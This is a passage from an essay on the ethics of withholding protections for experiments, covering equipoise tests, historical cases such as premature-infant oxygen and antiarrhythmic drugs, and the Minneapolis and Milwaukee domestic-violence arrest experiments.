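The severity of the possible harm therefore matters. London would allow a placebo in a trial of treatments for baldness or mild hay fever, although effective treatments exist, because going without them affects only personal interests and people can decide for themselves whether to accept that. For a condition that threatens basic interests, he would allow volunteers to forgo an effective treatment only if no other design could answer the question and the danger stayed within the firefighters' limit. London thus gives some weight to consent but, unlike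 Veatch, limits the risk that volunteers may accept.

Miller and Brody's argument about doctors and coin tosses has little force against London's version, because an economist can also have a duty not to knowingly give some people worse protection than others. London also avoids the double standard in the two depression studies by holding both to the same conditions, since going without treatment for major depression threatens participants' basic interests in either study.

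The principle is worded in terms of research participants, so how it applies to bystanders is less clear. A pedestrian who never enrolled in the camera experiment may appear in it only as an injury statistic. But giving people less protection because nobody asked them to take part would be perverse, so a reviewer should apply London's conditions to everyone whose protection the experiment removes.

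### What governments owe

MacKay starts with a dispute over Homebase, a New York City programme that helped households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, benefits and legal problems. The city tested the programme in 2010. Of 415 eligible households that enrolled, the city randomly assigned 208 to receive the service and 207 to go without it. Critics called the test unethical because they believed the programme worked, but they had no established principle to appeal to.

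MacKay argues that governments have duties of justice to provide residents with certain things, including personal security, education and health care. They therefore owe residents the best proven policy for providing each of them that is also attainable, meaning that it respects people's rights and that the government could sustain it if it raised and spent money justly. His principle of policy equipoise is that a government may run or authorize a trial of such a policy only if every group in it gets one of the following:

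- an option that experts do not know, or reasonably disagree about, being better or worse than the best proven attainable policy
- an option known to be better than that policy

To apply this principle, a reviewer has to identify what the government owes people, find the best proven attainable way of providing it, and compare each group's treatment with that. For Homebase, MacKay assumes that the city owes people access to adequate, permanent housing. There was some evidence that the programme helped. Shelter entry had risen more slowly in districts with it than in similar districts without it, and over 90% of the households it served stayed out of shelters for a year, though the second figure has no comparison group. If the evidence left no reasonable doubt that Homebase worked, and a just budget would have covered everyone eligible, the trial was wrong. Otherwise, it was consistent with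 the principle. MacKay does not say which is true.

This is more precise than asking whether a risk is excessive, but it requires a reviewer to decide what a just budget would contain, and MacKay acknowledges that people reasonably disagree about that. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine as analogous* rejects the comparison with medicine altogether and argues that policy has no equivalent of clinical equipoise. Picchio defends MacKay's version in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics*. MacKay's version covers contractors and researchers who act with a government's permission or money, but it does not directly apply to a company that tests its own product without either.

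MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, no longer treats equipoise as essential, and instead requires that nobody have a smaller chance than they ought to have of getting what the government owes them. A trial that gives people only a 50% chance of a protection fails this test if there is enough for everyone, but if there isn't, a lottery may be fair even when everyone knows that the protection works. Joffe and Truog, in *Equipoise and Randomization*, describe an early medical example in which the statistician Austin Bradford Hill defended random assignment in a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis on the grounds that there was too little of the drug to treat every eligible patient.

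Mexico did something similar in 1998 with Progresa, which paid poor mothers whose children attended school. The government randomly chose 314 of 495 poor rural communities to receive the payments first, and the other 181 waited until 2000. MacKay would accept this only if the communities had equally strong claims and the government could not have paid them all sooner. Withholding the payments from more people, or for longer, than the shortage required would be an injustice.

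### Failing to help and causing harm

These tests mainly concern what people receive and what they have agreed to. They do not directly address whether the city would be injuring pedestrians or merely ceasing to protect them, although many people think causing harm needs a much stronger justification than failing to prevent it. A city official might argue that speeding drivers cause the crashes, that the city never had to buy cameras, and that half the sites will go back to how they were.

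The philosopher Kukla held that researchers, like anyone else, may not knowingly prevent participants from receiving care they are morally entitled to. MacKay replied that if people cannot get that care anyway, a trial that offers them something worse does not prevent them from getting it. The trial is wrong only if someone had a duty to provide the care. Governments have demanding duties of this kind, but it is doubtful that researchers have them simply as human beings. Similarly, a city that switches cameras off takes something away from people, while a university that only compares roads with and without cameras does not.

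Withdrawing one's own help is not always the same as causing harm. Someone who salts the icy steps outside a block of flats every morning and then gives it up has only stopped helping, whereas a neighbour who sweeps the salt away is responsible for the falls that follow. The city owns the cameras, so it looks more like the person who stops salting, but that comparison may not hold once we consider what else the city has done.

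People and institutions adjust to a protection. Suppose the city withdrew the crossing patrol from one street when it installed a camera. The street had 10 injuries a year with the patrol, has 6 with the camera, and would have 12 with neither. Switching off the camera adds 6 injuries a year. The official can argue that 4 of them are a return to normal, but the other 2 would not have happened if the city had never installed the camera. The city caused those 2, even if a driver was also to blame.

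The official's argument is also weak when the experimenter controls the hazard. A factory that takes the guard off a machine and keeps the machine running is endangering its workers, and it cannot claim to have merely stopped protecting them. A company that withholds a safeguard from its own dangerous product is in much the same position. The city's position is less clear, since other people drive the cars, but it built the roads and sets the speed limits.

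It also matters whether the city has promised the protection. If it has told parents that a camera protects the crossing outside a school, they may let their children walk there alone. Switching the camera off without telling them breaks the promise and exposes the children to a risk their parents thought the city had dealt with.

MacKay considers it irrelevant that New York had offered Homebase for years, because what matters is whether residents had a claim of justice to it. That seems right for a benefit nobody has planned around, but not for one that has changed how people behave. Where people do have such a claim, as in MacKay's example of government health insurance, he thinks taking the benefit away for a trial is unjust even if the loss is temporary. So the official could be right about not causing harm and still act wrongly, because a government can owe people protection from dangers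 it did not create.

### The speed cameras

Suppose that serious injuries at the camera sites fell by 30% after the city installed the cameras. Most road-safety researchers attribute the fall to the cameras. A quarter of them think the cameras do nothing, because the city chose sites that had just had an unusually high number of crashes, and the number would probably have fallen anyway. The 100 sites in the experiment now have a total of 40 serious injuries a year. If the majority is right, they would have about 57 without cameras, so switching the cameras off for a year would lead to about 17 more serious injuries. The city can afford to keep all 200 cameras running, and it has not asked anyone's permission.

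The table gives the verdicts on this case (top row) and on three variations.

| Case | Miller and Brody | Veatch | London | MacKay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of experts think the cameras do nothing | No, without consent | No | Yes | Yes |
| All experts think they help but disagree about how much | No, without consent | No | No | No |
| All experts think they help, but the city can afford to run only 100 | No, without consent | No | Probably | Yes, among sites with equal claims |
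| All experts think they help, and everyone at risk has agreed | Yes, if the risk is not excessive | Yes | Only within the firefighters' limit and if no other design would do | No |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. A sceptic who thinks the cameras prevent 10% of injuries rather than 30% still believes a road is safer with one. Disagreement about the size of an effect can be well worth resolving, but it does not create equipoise between having a protection and not having it. It might create equipoise between cameras and something else that costs the same, such as raised crossings, and the city could compare those two instead.

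The third row applies only if the shortage is genuine, so a city that cut its camera budget to run the experiment would not qualify. A site outside a school probably has a stronger claim to a camera than one on an empty ring road. The answer for London is only "probably" because it depends on whether a camera the city cannot afford to run counts as an available option.

The last row is unrealistic for a city, but it shows the differences between the tests most clearly. Veatch would let people accept the risk, London would let them accept some of it, and MacKay would normally refuse, although he allows that a large enough benefit might occasionally outweigh a minor unfairness. London's and MacKay's tests can also differ depending on who runs the cameras and why. London's applies to rules that only manage traffic flow, which MacKay exempts, and to a private toll road that acts without government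 permission or funding, which MacKay's principle does not directly cover.

For a protection that people share and cannot individually decline, London's and MacKay's tests are more useful, because they can separate reasonable experiments from unreasonable ones when nobody has consented. But a reviewer should also ask, as Miller and Brody do, whether the risk is excessive. In a city of 500,000 people, 17 extra serious injuries is an average risk of about 1 in 30,000 per person, which may not seem excessive until one thinks of it as 17 people. The question is needed because expert disagreement would justify the experiment just as well if 170 extra injuries were expected.

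The city may also have a better option than switching off existing cameras. If it plans to install another 100 and can only manage a few each month, it can choose the order at random and compare the sites that have cameras with those still waiting. This takes no protection away from anyone and adds no delay beyond what the shortage requires. If this comparison would answer the question, London's first condition rules out switching off the existing cameras, even if experts are divided, because the risk would be unnecessary.

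## Trusted protections that failed when tested

If every road-safety researcher agreed that speed cameras prevent injuries, a city normally could not switch them off for an experiment under London's and MacKay's tests. Whether that is a good rule depends partly on how often such agreement is right. Doctors and officials have sometimes been very confident in protections that turned out to be useless or harmful, and discovered the mistake only by comparing people who had the protection with similar people who did not.

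### Oxygen for premature babies

In the early 1940s, doctors in Boston noticed a new kind of blindness in premature babies. The disease, retrolental fibroplasia, makes blood vessels in the retina grow abnormally and can leave scars that destroy sight. William Silverman's history of the epidemic, *Retrolental Fibroplasia* (Neonatology on the Web), estimates that it had blinded about 10,000 children by 1953, a figure he calls an educated guess.

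Many hospitals kept premature babies in oxygen-enriched incubators for weeks. Day (1980), in a chapter also called *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, explains why this seemed sensible. Most deaths among these babies appeared to involve breathing problems, and extra oxygen often made irregular breathing regular. Young animals could live in pure oxygen without obvious harm. Eye damage seemed to appear only days or weeks after exposure, which made oxygen seem an unlikely cause. Some doctors treated the early stages of the disease with more oxygen.

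Comparisons between hospitals gave conflicting results. In Melbourne, the disease affected 19% of babies at a hospital that used oxygen freely and 7% at two that used less. In Paris, however, scarring was no more common with continuous oxygen (6%) than with very little (8%). Doctors in New Orleans traced 96 children who had spent at least four weeks in what they believed was 50% oxygen, and none had the disease. People realised only later that the incubators had open louvres, which had probably let the oxygen escape.

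A trial at Gallinger Municipal Hospital in Washington, published in 1952, assigned babies alternately to high or low oxygen. According to the history on Neonatology on the Web, reviewers of the grant application feared that the investigators would "kill a lot of babies by anoxia to test a wild idea" (anoxia is a lack of oxygen). Some of the older nurses shared this fear, and at night they turned on the oxygen for babies in the low-oxygen group, then turned it off before going home. This would have made the groups more alike, but severe disease still developed in 7 of 28 babies on high oxygen and none of 37 on low oxygen. The report did not give the number of deaths, so readers could not tell whether more babies had died on low oxygen, as the nurses feared.

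When specialists met in 1953 to plan a larger trial, some thought the evidence against oxygen was already so strong that another trial would be immoral. Others thought restricting oxygen would expose babies to an unjustified risk of death and brain damage. Most wanted a trial, and the planners tried to limit both dangers. For the first three months, 18 hospitals randomly assigned a third of the babies to routine oxygen and the rest to oxygen only when a doctor thought they needed it. By then, 68 babies had entered the routine group, and there was no clear difference in survival between the two groups. Every new baby after that received restricted oxygen.

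Scarring developed in 12 of the 53 babies on routine oxygen whom doctors could follow up (23%), compared with 35 of 533 on restricted oxygen (7%). At the routine group's rate, about 120 of the 533 would have had scarring. Most of the 533 entered after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not purely randomized, but the difference is large and agrees with the Gallinger result. The babies who went without the trusted treatment did better, at least in their eyesight. Day reports that in 1980 a man who had lost his sight after the trial assigned him to routine oxygen won $2.88 million in New York.

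The trial was much less informative about deaths, probably because it included too few babies. During the randomized period, 15 of 68 babies on routine oxygen died (22%), compared with 36 of 144 on restricted oxygen (25%). According to a later calculation for a smaller trial at Bellevue Hospital, given in the notes on Neonatology on the Web, a trial would need 313 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in the death rate.

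The investigators had also enrolled only babies who survived their first 48 hours. Babies who died earlier could not have provided data on eye damage, and leaving oxygen unrestricted at the start made the trial more acceptable to nurses who opposed restriction. But during that year, 634 other babies in the same weight range died within 48 hours, while 166 of the 786 enrolled babies died later. The trial therefore did not test restriction during the first 48 hours, when nearly four fifths of the deaths occurred.

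Hospitals nevertheless adopted a general limit of 40% oxygen, which the trial had not tested either. According to Neonatology on the Web, the first-week death rate among premature babies at Johns Hopkins Hospital rose from 8% in 1944–48 to 13% in 1954–58, though other things may have changed between those periods. A researcher named Cross later estimated from national death rates that restricting oxygen in England and Wales may have caused some 16 deaths for every baby whose sight it saved. Silverman considers this impossible to prove, but he thinks the nurses' fears were not entirely groundless.

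### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to prevent deaths too. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey answered by 65 university cardiologists, more of them said they would treat a patient when the underlying heart disease was more severe, so the patients in most danger were the most likely to receive a drug.

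The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning directly. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs and recorded their heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to either a drug that had worked for them or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the corresponding placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final count, in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was 63 deaths among the 755 patients assigned to the two drugs and 26 among the 743 assigned to placebo.

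Failure to suppress the extra beats could not explain this difference, because the drugs had already suppressed them in everyone in the comparison. Most of the difference came from non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The drugs removed a warning sign of sudden death while making sudden death more likely. Judging them by how well they suppressed extra beats would have made harmful drugs look protective, whereas counting defibrillator shocks only exaggerated a real benefit.

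The manufacturers already had records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs, and *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that these records had shown no sign of the danger. If those patients had faced the same added risk as the ones in the trial, the drugs would have killed about 140 of them. They may have been healthier, or doctors may have followed them for less time. But people with serious heart disease are also known to die suddenly, so even a large number of extra deaths can be mistaken for deaths from the disease.

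The number of deaths these drugs caused outside the trial is disputed. Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine* alleged that this generation of drugs had caused deaths on the scale of a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues set out to check the allegation against drug sales and national death rates from coronary disease in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. Such figures might reveal a toll that large, but they could easily miss a smaller one. In the trial, the drugs caused about 47 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in ten months.

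### Frightening children away from crime

"Scared Straight" programmes take young offenders, or children at risk of offending, to a prison where inmates tell them about life inside. A television documentary in the late 1970s made a programme at a New Jersey prison famous. Like arrest after a domestic assault, the visits are meant to deter crime, and a teenager who comes out shaken can easily seem like evidence that they do.

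*'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of experiments that compared young people who attended such programs with similar ones who did not. A 2013 version of the review covered nine American experiments with 946 participants, mostly teenagers. The young people who attended were more likely to commit crimes afterwards.

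The reviewers expressed the effect as an odds ratio, the odds of offending among young people who made the visit divided by the odds among those who did not. A ratio above 1 means the programme did harm. When they left out one experiment with inadequate randomization and another that had lost track of many participants, the ratio was 1.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.58. If 30 in every 100 young people would have offended without the visit, a ratio of 1.68 means that about 42 would offend after it, with a confidence interval from 32 to 53.

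The control groups were better off for not visiting a prison. The review does not show how many children the programmes had harmed elsewhere, but at the rate in this example, taking 1,000 children to a prison would produce about 120 additional young offenders. Petrosino and colleagues concluded that the programmes were worse than doing nothing, and that any agency permitting them must evaluate them rigorously.

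### A warning that seemed harmless

An alert on a doctor's screen looks safer than oxygen or heart drugs, which act on the body and can damage it. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. In The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021), the kidney specialist F. Perry Wilson recalls how often he and his colleagues felt they could have done more for a patient if someone had called them earlier. An alert would only bring together information already in the patient's record, so Wilson reasoned that it must carry minimal risk. The ethics committee agreed and allowed a trial without patients' consent.

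In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to have either an alert that appeared when staff opened their records or no alert. Staff recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% of those without, and ordered slightly more tests and intravenous fluids for patients with the alert. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without. The difference in deaths alone varied by type of hospital.

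| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with alert | Deaths without alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching | 765 | 59 (15.6%) | 33 (8.6%) |
| Four teaching | 5,265 | 213 (7.9%) | 232 (9.0%) |
| All six | 6,030 | 272 (8.9%) | 265 (8.9%) |

If the difference in the top row is real, the alert caused about 27 deaths in the two smaller hospitals. The death rate there had also been 8.6% before the trial, which makes it less likely that the patients without the alert were just lucky. But the investigators had planned to compare individual hospitals, and grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. They reviewed every death at the two hospitals and found no mechanism by which the alert could have caused them. The middle row also shows about 27 fewer deaths than expected with the alert, and dismissing that difference as chance would be a reason for caution about the top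 row too.

Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating, which seems right, but their statement that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect" goes too far. The trial did undermine the argument that an alert must be safe because it only provides information. An alert could distract staff from something more urgent, or prompt them to treat a patient who would have done better without treatment.

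Later evidence leaves the question open. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomized studies reported better outcomes with alerts, while the randomized trials were less encouraging. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 randomized and non-randomized studies covering 41,837 patients. They found no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03). Dialysis use was 16% higher with alerts, which could mean either overtreatment or timely care.

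Hospitals were already using kidney alerts before these results. The UK Renal Registry reports that NHS England required every blood-testing laboratory to introduce them in 2014, and according to a data catalogue run by HDR UK, about 3.6 million people have triggered one since 2015. These alerts appear beside the test result without interrupting anyone, so the American trial is not evidence that they have hurt people. But they spread on much the same assumption, and Wilson found it strange that a hospital could adopt an alert with no real oversight when studying one rigorously might be impossible.

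### How often confidence is misplaced

These cases are well known because the results were shocking, so they cannot be used to estimate how often trusted protections fail. The Salk vaccine worked, and it also had a plausible mechanism and enthusiastic supporters.

According to *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues reviewed a much less selective group of 743 trials from the US National Cancer Institute's portfolio, conducted between 1955 and 2000. The new treatment was better by a statistically significant margin in 24% of the results, and the researchers who ran the trials favoured it in 41% of comparisons. *When is it rational to participate in a clinical trial?* gives the corresponding figure for standard treatment as 59%. Investigators usually run a cancer trial only if they have hopes for the new drug, so those hopes seem to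 have been a poor guide to the result.

It would be a mistake to apply these percentages to a speed camera or a filter. The cancer trials compared a new treatment with an established one, and a new drug can do worse than the established one and still be much better than nothing. The trials are also a selected group. If ethics committees approve trials only when experts are unsure, the results should split fairly evenly between new and established treatments, however reliable experts are when they agree. A reviewer can use the record to judge what to expect when a quarter of road-safety researchers think the cameras do nothing, but can learn very little from it about cases where all of them think the cameras work.

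A reversal rate for established practices would be closer to what a reviewer needs, but it would have a similar problem. Researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, so the share of tested practices that fail probably overstates the share of all practices that would fail if tested.

### From blocked actions to prevented harm

Reviewers can learn more from how these mistakes happened than from how many there were. In each case, people could see the protection doing something that ought to help: babies breathed more regularly, extra heartbeats disappeared, teenagers looked frightened, and doctors recorded more diagnoses. But people couldn't tell from these effects that the protection was causing harm in another way.

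The filter that blocked 1,000 actions has the same weakness. It prevented 60 harms, but 700 of the blocked actions were harmless. Suppose one in ten of those 700 blocks causes harm, perhaps because a security update never gets installed. The filter then causes 70 harms, 10 more than it prevents. If the number of blocks doubled in the same proportions, the net harm would double to 20.

A reviewer should expect an operator who wants to run a holdout to have specific evidence for doubting the protection, such as reports of damage caused by the blocks themselves. The failure of other protections is not a reason to withhold this one, because an operator could use that argument to justify switching off anything. The doctors who doubted oxygen for premature babies in 1953 had specific evidence, including the Melbourne figures and the Gallinger trial.

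## The domestic violence arrest experiments

In the 1980s, police in several American cities ran experiments that randomized whether officers arrested someone suspected of assaulting a partner. The arrest was supposed to protect the partner, whereas the trials of oxygen for premature babies assigned the treatment to the people it was supposed to help.

Police rarely made arrests for domestic violence at the time. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) describes three positions on how they should respond. Many officers did as little as possible, because they thought the courts would not punish the offender and the couple's problems had no solution. Clinical psychologists wanted officers to mediate. Many women's groups wanted them to treat the violence as a crime and make arrests. Supporters of arrest could cite a study of spouse killings, which found that police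 had intervened at least once in the previous two years in 85% of cases, but the study did not show whether arrests would have saved any lives.

### The Minneapolis lottery

From March 1981 to August 1982, some Minneapolis officers carried pads of randomly ordered report forms in three colours. At each eligible call, the colour of the top form determined whether the officer arrested the suspect, sent the suspect away for eight hours, or gave advice, which could include mediation. Most arrested suspects spent a night in jail, but judges later imposed a penalty on only 3 of 136.

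The experiment covered only misdemeanours, which are less serious crimes. The suspect and victim both had to be present when police arrived, and officers needed reasonable grounds to believe that in the past four hours the suspect had assaulted a spouse or someone they lived with. State law allowed an arrest in these cases but did not require one. The experiment excluded cases with severe or life-threatening injuries. Officers were also supposed to leave out cases in which the suspect tried to attack them, both people were injured, or the victim persistently demanded an arrest.

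The table shows how many suspects received the response chosen by lottery and how many repeated the violence within six months. The percentages are approximate because Sherman and Berk adjusted them statistically.

| Response chosen by lottery | Suspects | Received it | Repeat violence (police records) | Repeat violence (victim interviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 92 | 91 | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 108 | 84 | 19% | 37% |
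| Separation | 114 | 83 | 24% | 33% |

Officers did not follow the lottery in 56 of the 314 cases, or 18%. In 45 of these they arrested a suspect who had been assigned a different response, perhaps because the suspect refused to leave. Grouping suspects by what police did would therefore put too many difficult people in the arrest group and make arrest look less effective. Grouping them by their assigned response avoids this, but it may still understate the benefit of arrest, because police also arrested some suspects in the other groups.

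Another problem, harder to detect, was that officers could see the next form before they reached a call, so they could leave a case out if they disliked the response the form required. Observers rode along to check, but eligible cases were too rare for this to work. If officers left out the most dangerous suspects whenever the form ruled out an arrest, this too would have made arrest look less effective than it was.

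Some accounts of the experiment give 314 cases and others 330. Sherman and Berk had 314 case reports and explain that 330 counts the few repeat victims twice. This may not fully explain the difference, because Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, in *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (1992), mention 25 repeat couples among the 330, which would leave 305. The discrepancy does not seem to affect the main result. In *Police Responses to Family Violence Incidents* (1988), Berk and Sherman analysed police records for 330 cases and again found much less repeat violence after assignment to arrest than after assignment to separation.

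The interviews are weaker evidence than the records. Researchers managed to interview 205 victims at least once, and only 161 completed all 12 follow-up interviews. The interviews covered threats and property damage as well as assaults. Arrest did best on both measures, but its advantage was clear only over separation in the police records and only over advice in the interviews. Its other advantages could have been chance.

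If the percentages from police records are right, arresting every suspect would have stopped roughly 25 more of them from repeating the violence within six months. Much like the children who received salt water in the Salk trial, their victims went without a protection so that its effect could be measured.

### From one city to a national policy

Sherman and Berk warned that, because their sample was small, they might have missed some kinds of suspect for whom arrest made matters worse. They thought it was too early for legislatures to require arrest in all minor domestic assaults, but they advised police to arrest suspects in most of them.

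Sherman also worked hard to publicize the result. Sherman and Cohn recount in *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy* that he persuaded a television station to film the experiment, gave preliminary results to the *New York Times* a year before the final ones were ready, and timed the final announcement for a holiday weekend, when there would be less competing news. More than 300 newspapers carried it. In a survey of 117 police departments in large cities, the share that preferred arrest for minor domestic assaults rose from 10% in 1984 to 43% in 1986. Of the respondents who had heard of the experiment by 1986, 45% said it had influenced their department's policy. Other influences included a federal task force that recommended changes and a jury award of $2.6 million against a Connecticut police department that had failed to protect a woman from her husband.

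Some states went further and made arrest compulsory. Sherman and colleagues count about 15 of them, but *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects* (Sherman and Harris, 2014) says more than half of state legislatures passed such laws in the 1980s.

Richard Lempert, who edited the *Law & Society Review*, complained in 1984 that the experiment had received too much publicity too soon, and that police departments acting on its result might do more harm than good. *Humility Is a Virtue* (Lempert 1989) gives his reasons. Minneapolis has an unusual population and climate, and it kept suspects in jail overnight, while other cities might release them within hours. The experiment did not measure whether arrested men lost their jobs, or whether the men whom arrest did not deter became more violent. The police records could also be misleading, because women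 might have stopped calling after an arrest even if the beatings continued.

Sherman and Cohn thought this unlikely. Someone other than the victim had made the call in 55% of the original cases, and victims were about equally willing to give interviews whatever the police had done. They also argued that victims' calls would have had to stop completely to account for the whole difference between the groups. Lempert replied that a partial fall in calls would be enough to make the difference statistically unreliable. He was right, though he suspected that a larger study would have confirmed the benefit of arrest.

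The more general dispute was about how much evidence should be enough to change a policy. Sherman and Cohn pointed out that existing police practice had almost no evidence behind it, and that waiting for a better study would leave more women without a protection that probably worked. They added that medical regulators often approve a drug after one large trial. Lempert accepted that doing nothing was also a choice. He said that if he were a police chief with a policy against arrest, he would change it, though he would not make arrest compulsory. He objected to a media campaign because it would predictably spread the result without its warnings.

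This seems to be what happened, since some states adopted the rule that Sherman and Berk had advised against. But the publicity also helped researchers to repeat the experiment. Of the 117 departments, 12 were willing to try it before the final announcement and 26 were willing afterward. The National Institute of Justice, which had paid for the Minneapolis experiment, funded six replications. Compulsory arrest laws, however, made it impossible to repeat the experiment in the states that passed them.

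### What the replications found

Sherman and Harris summarise the five replications that had produced results by the early 1990s. Arrest consistently reduced repeat offending among employed suspects, but either made no difference to it or doubled it among unemployed suspects. A 2002 pooled analysis by Maxwell, Garner and Fagan found a small average benefit and, according to Sherman and Harris, confirmed the difference between employed and unemployed suspects.

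The Milwaukee replication was the most carefully controlled. From April 1987 to August 1988, 35 officers enrolled 1,200 cases. An officer first decided that a case was eligible and then contacted the researchers, who opened a sealed envelope containing a randomly assigned response. The response was an ordinary arrest (about 11 hours in custody), a short arrest (a few hours), or a warning that police would make an arrest if they had to return that evening. Officers could no longer leave out a case because they disliked the assigned response, and they carried out that response 98% of the time.

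For at least the first month, victims reported less repeat violence after either kind of arrest than after a warning. This advantage disappeared after seven to nine months, and from then on the arrested suspects did worse than those who were warned. In follow-up interviews at least six months after the incident, 35% of victims reported new violence after an ordinary arrest, 30% after a short arrest and 31% after a warning. The original Minneapolis results covered only six months, too short a period to show such a reversal. Sherman and Cohn report that later analyses disagreed about how long the benefit lasted there. In police records, the benefit continued beyond six months, but in victim interviews most of it had disappeared by then.

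Sherman and colleagues also compared different kinds of suspect, using reports that police made to a women's shelter whenever they encountered domestic violence. The table gives the number of reports per 100 suspects per year.

| Suspects | Ordinary arrest | Short arrest | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 50 | 48 | 60 |
| Unemployed | 75 | 84 | 52 |
| White | 27 | 49 | 52 |
| Black | 73 | 74 | 55 |

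On these figures, ordinary arrests prevented about 25 incidents a year for every 100 white suspects and added about 18 for every 100 Black suspects. Sherman and colleagues estimated that Milwaukee police would arrest three Black suspects for every white one. At that ratio, compulsory arrest would cause about 54 incidents, mostly against Black women, for every 25 it prevented, mostly against white women.

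This estimate should be treated with caution. The researchers did not randomize suspects separately within each group, partly because they feared that the political controversy would end the experiment. The result also depends on counting offenses rather than offenders. About 27% of Black suspects reoffended within six months of an ordinary arrest and 26% within six months of a warning, but those who reoffended did so more often after an arrest. However, the pattern for employment fits Sherman's prediction, made before the experiment, that people with less to lose would be harder to deter. The other replications that Sherman and colleagues cite found something similar.

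### Deaths over 23 years

Sherman and Harris later searched state and national death records for all 1,125 Milwaukee victims. After 23 years, 91 of them had died. The death rate was 93 per 1,000 among victims whose partners were randomly assigned to arrest and 57 per 1,000 among those whose partners were assigned to a warning. The rate was 64% higher in the arrest group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 163%. If victims in the arrest group had died at the same rate as those in the warning group, there would have been about 27 fewer deaths.

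The researchers had expected to learn whether arrest affected the number of murders, but only three of the 91 victims who died were murdered, and the murder rate was the same in both groups. Most died of heart disease and other illnesses. No single cause of death differed between the groups by a statistically significant margin.

Among African-American victims, the death rate was 98% higher after an arrest than after a warning. Among white victims it was 9% higher, but the interval runs from 51% lower to 143% higher, which includes 98%, so the study doesn't establish that the effect differs by race. The most extreme result was among employed African-American victims, of whom 14 of 125 died after a partner's arrest and none of 67 after a warning. This was one of 22 subgroup comparisons, and a comparison that small can easily exaggerate a difference.

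Nobody knows how an arrest could cause a death from heart disease many years later. Police handcuffed nearly all the arrested suspects, usually in front of the victim, and one hypothesis is that this added to the stress of people already traumatised by violence. But the researchers had no measurements of stress and had lost contact with the victims after the original interviews. The two groups also differed somewhat at the start in suspects' employment and both partners' arrest records, although adjusting for this raised the estimated increase from 64% to 85%. Some deaths are probably missing from the records, but there is no obvious reason why more should be missing from one group than the other.

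Random assignment makes these figures much harder to dismiss than an ordinary comparison between couples with and without an arrest. But Sherman and Harris were exploring the data and had not predicted the result, the lower end of the main interval is close to no effect, and the study covers one city. The finding is a good reason to search the death records from the other experiments, but it is not enough to conclude that arresting abusers kills their partners.

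### The suspect in the lottery and the victim at home

Randomly replacing some arrests with warnings gives suspects a chance of leniency, but it may also remove a protection from victims. Sherman and colleagues consider only the suspect's side when they say that Milwaukee's existing policy improved the experiment's "ethical posture". The city had made arrest mandatory in May 1986, so the experiment could only make the police response milder. It therefore withheld from about 400 victims a protection that city policy had promised them, which in software terms made it a holdout.

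Minneapolis was different, because officers there had no duty to arrest. Some told the researchers that they always arrested when they had the grounds, and others never did, so a victim's protection already depended on who answered the call. The experiment probably increased the number of arrests, since police arrested 43% of the suspects in it, compared with 17% of violent misdemeanour suspects in a 1966 study of three other cities. Most victims in the advice and separation groups probably lost no protection they would otherwise have had.

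The people who knew most about domestic violence also disagreed about arrest in 1981, and hardly anyone had studied what happened after the police left. The Minneapolis experiment would therefore probably have been permissible under MacKay's policy equipoise. Whether there was still enough doubt by the time of the Milwaukee experiment is less clear. One feminist organisation lobbied the city council to reject that experiment, arguing that Minneapolis had proved the value of arrest and that withholding it would put victims at risk. Sherman answered that cities differ and that Milwaukee's victims would be better off in the long run with evidence from their own city. The council approved the experiment.

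Sherman's position was awkward, because he had spent years publicising the Minneapolis result. Soon after the Milwaukee experiment ended, he and Cohn wrote that a doctor who failed to use a treatment backed by this much evidence could have faced a malpractice suit. If so, it is hard to see how police could properly withhold arrest from a third of the Milwaukee cases. Lempert's doubts are a much better defence of the experiment. He had argued since 1984 that a result from one city might not hold elsewhere, and had identified specific ways arrest might do harm.

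Excluding serious cases limited the danger to victims. Milwaukee officers excluded 53 cases because the victim seemed to be in imminent danger and 46 because of serious injury. But officers had to judge the danger during a short visit, and a minor assault can be followed by a worse one. Victims could also keep their case out of either experiment by insisting on an arrest, but officers recorded only 13 such exclusions among more than 2,000 Milwaukee cases. A victim who did not know that insisting would make a difference had little reason to persist, especially with the suspect in the room. Neither suspects nor victims in Milwaukee had consented to random assignment, and a victim's failure to insist on an arrest was weak evidence of agreement.

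### The Federal Judicial Center's test

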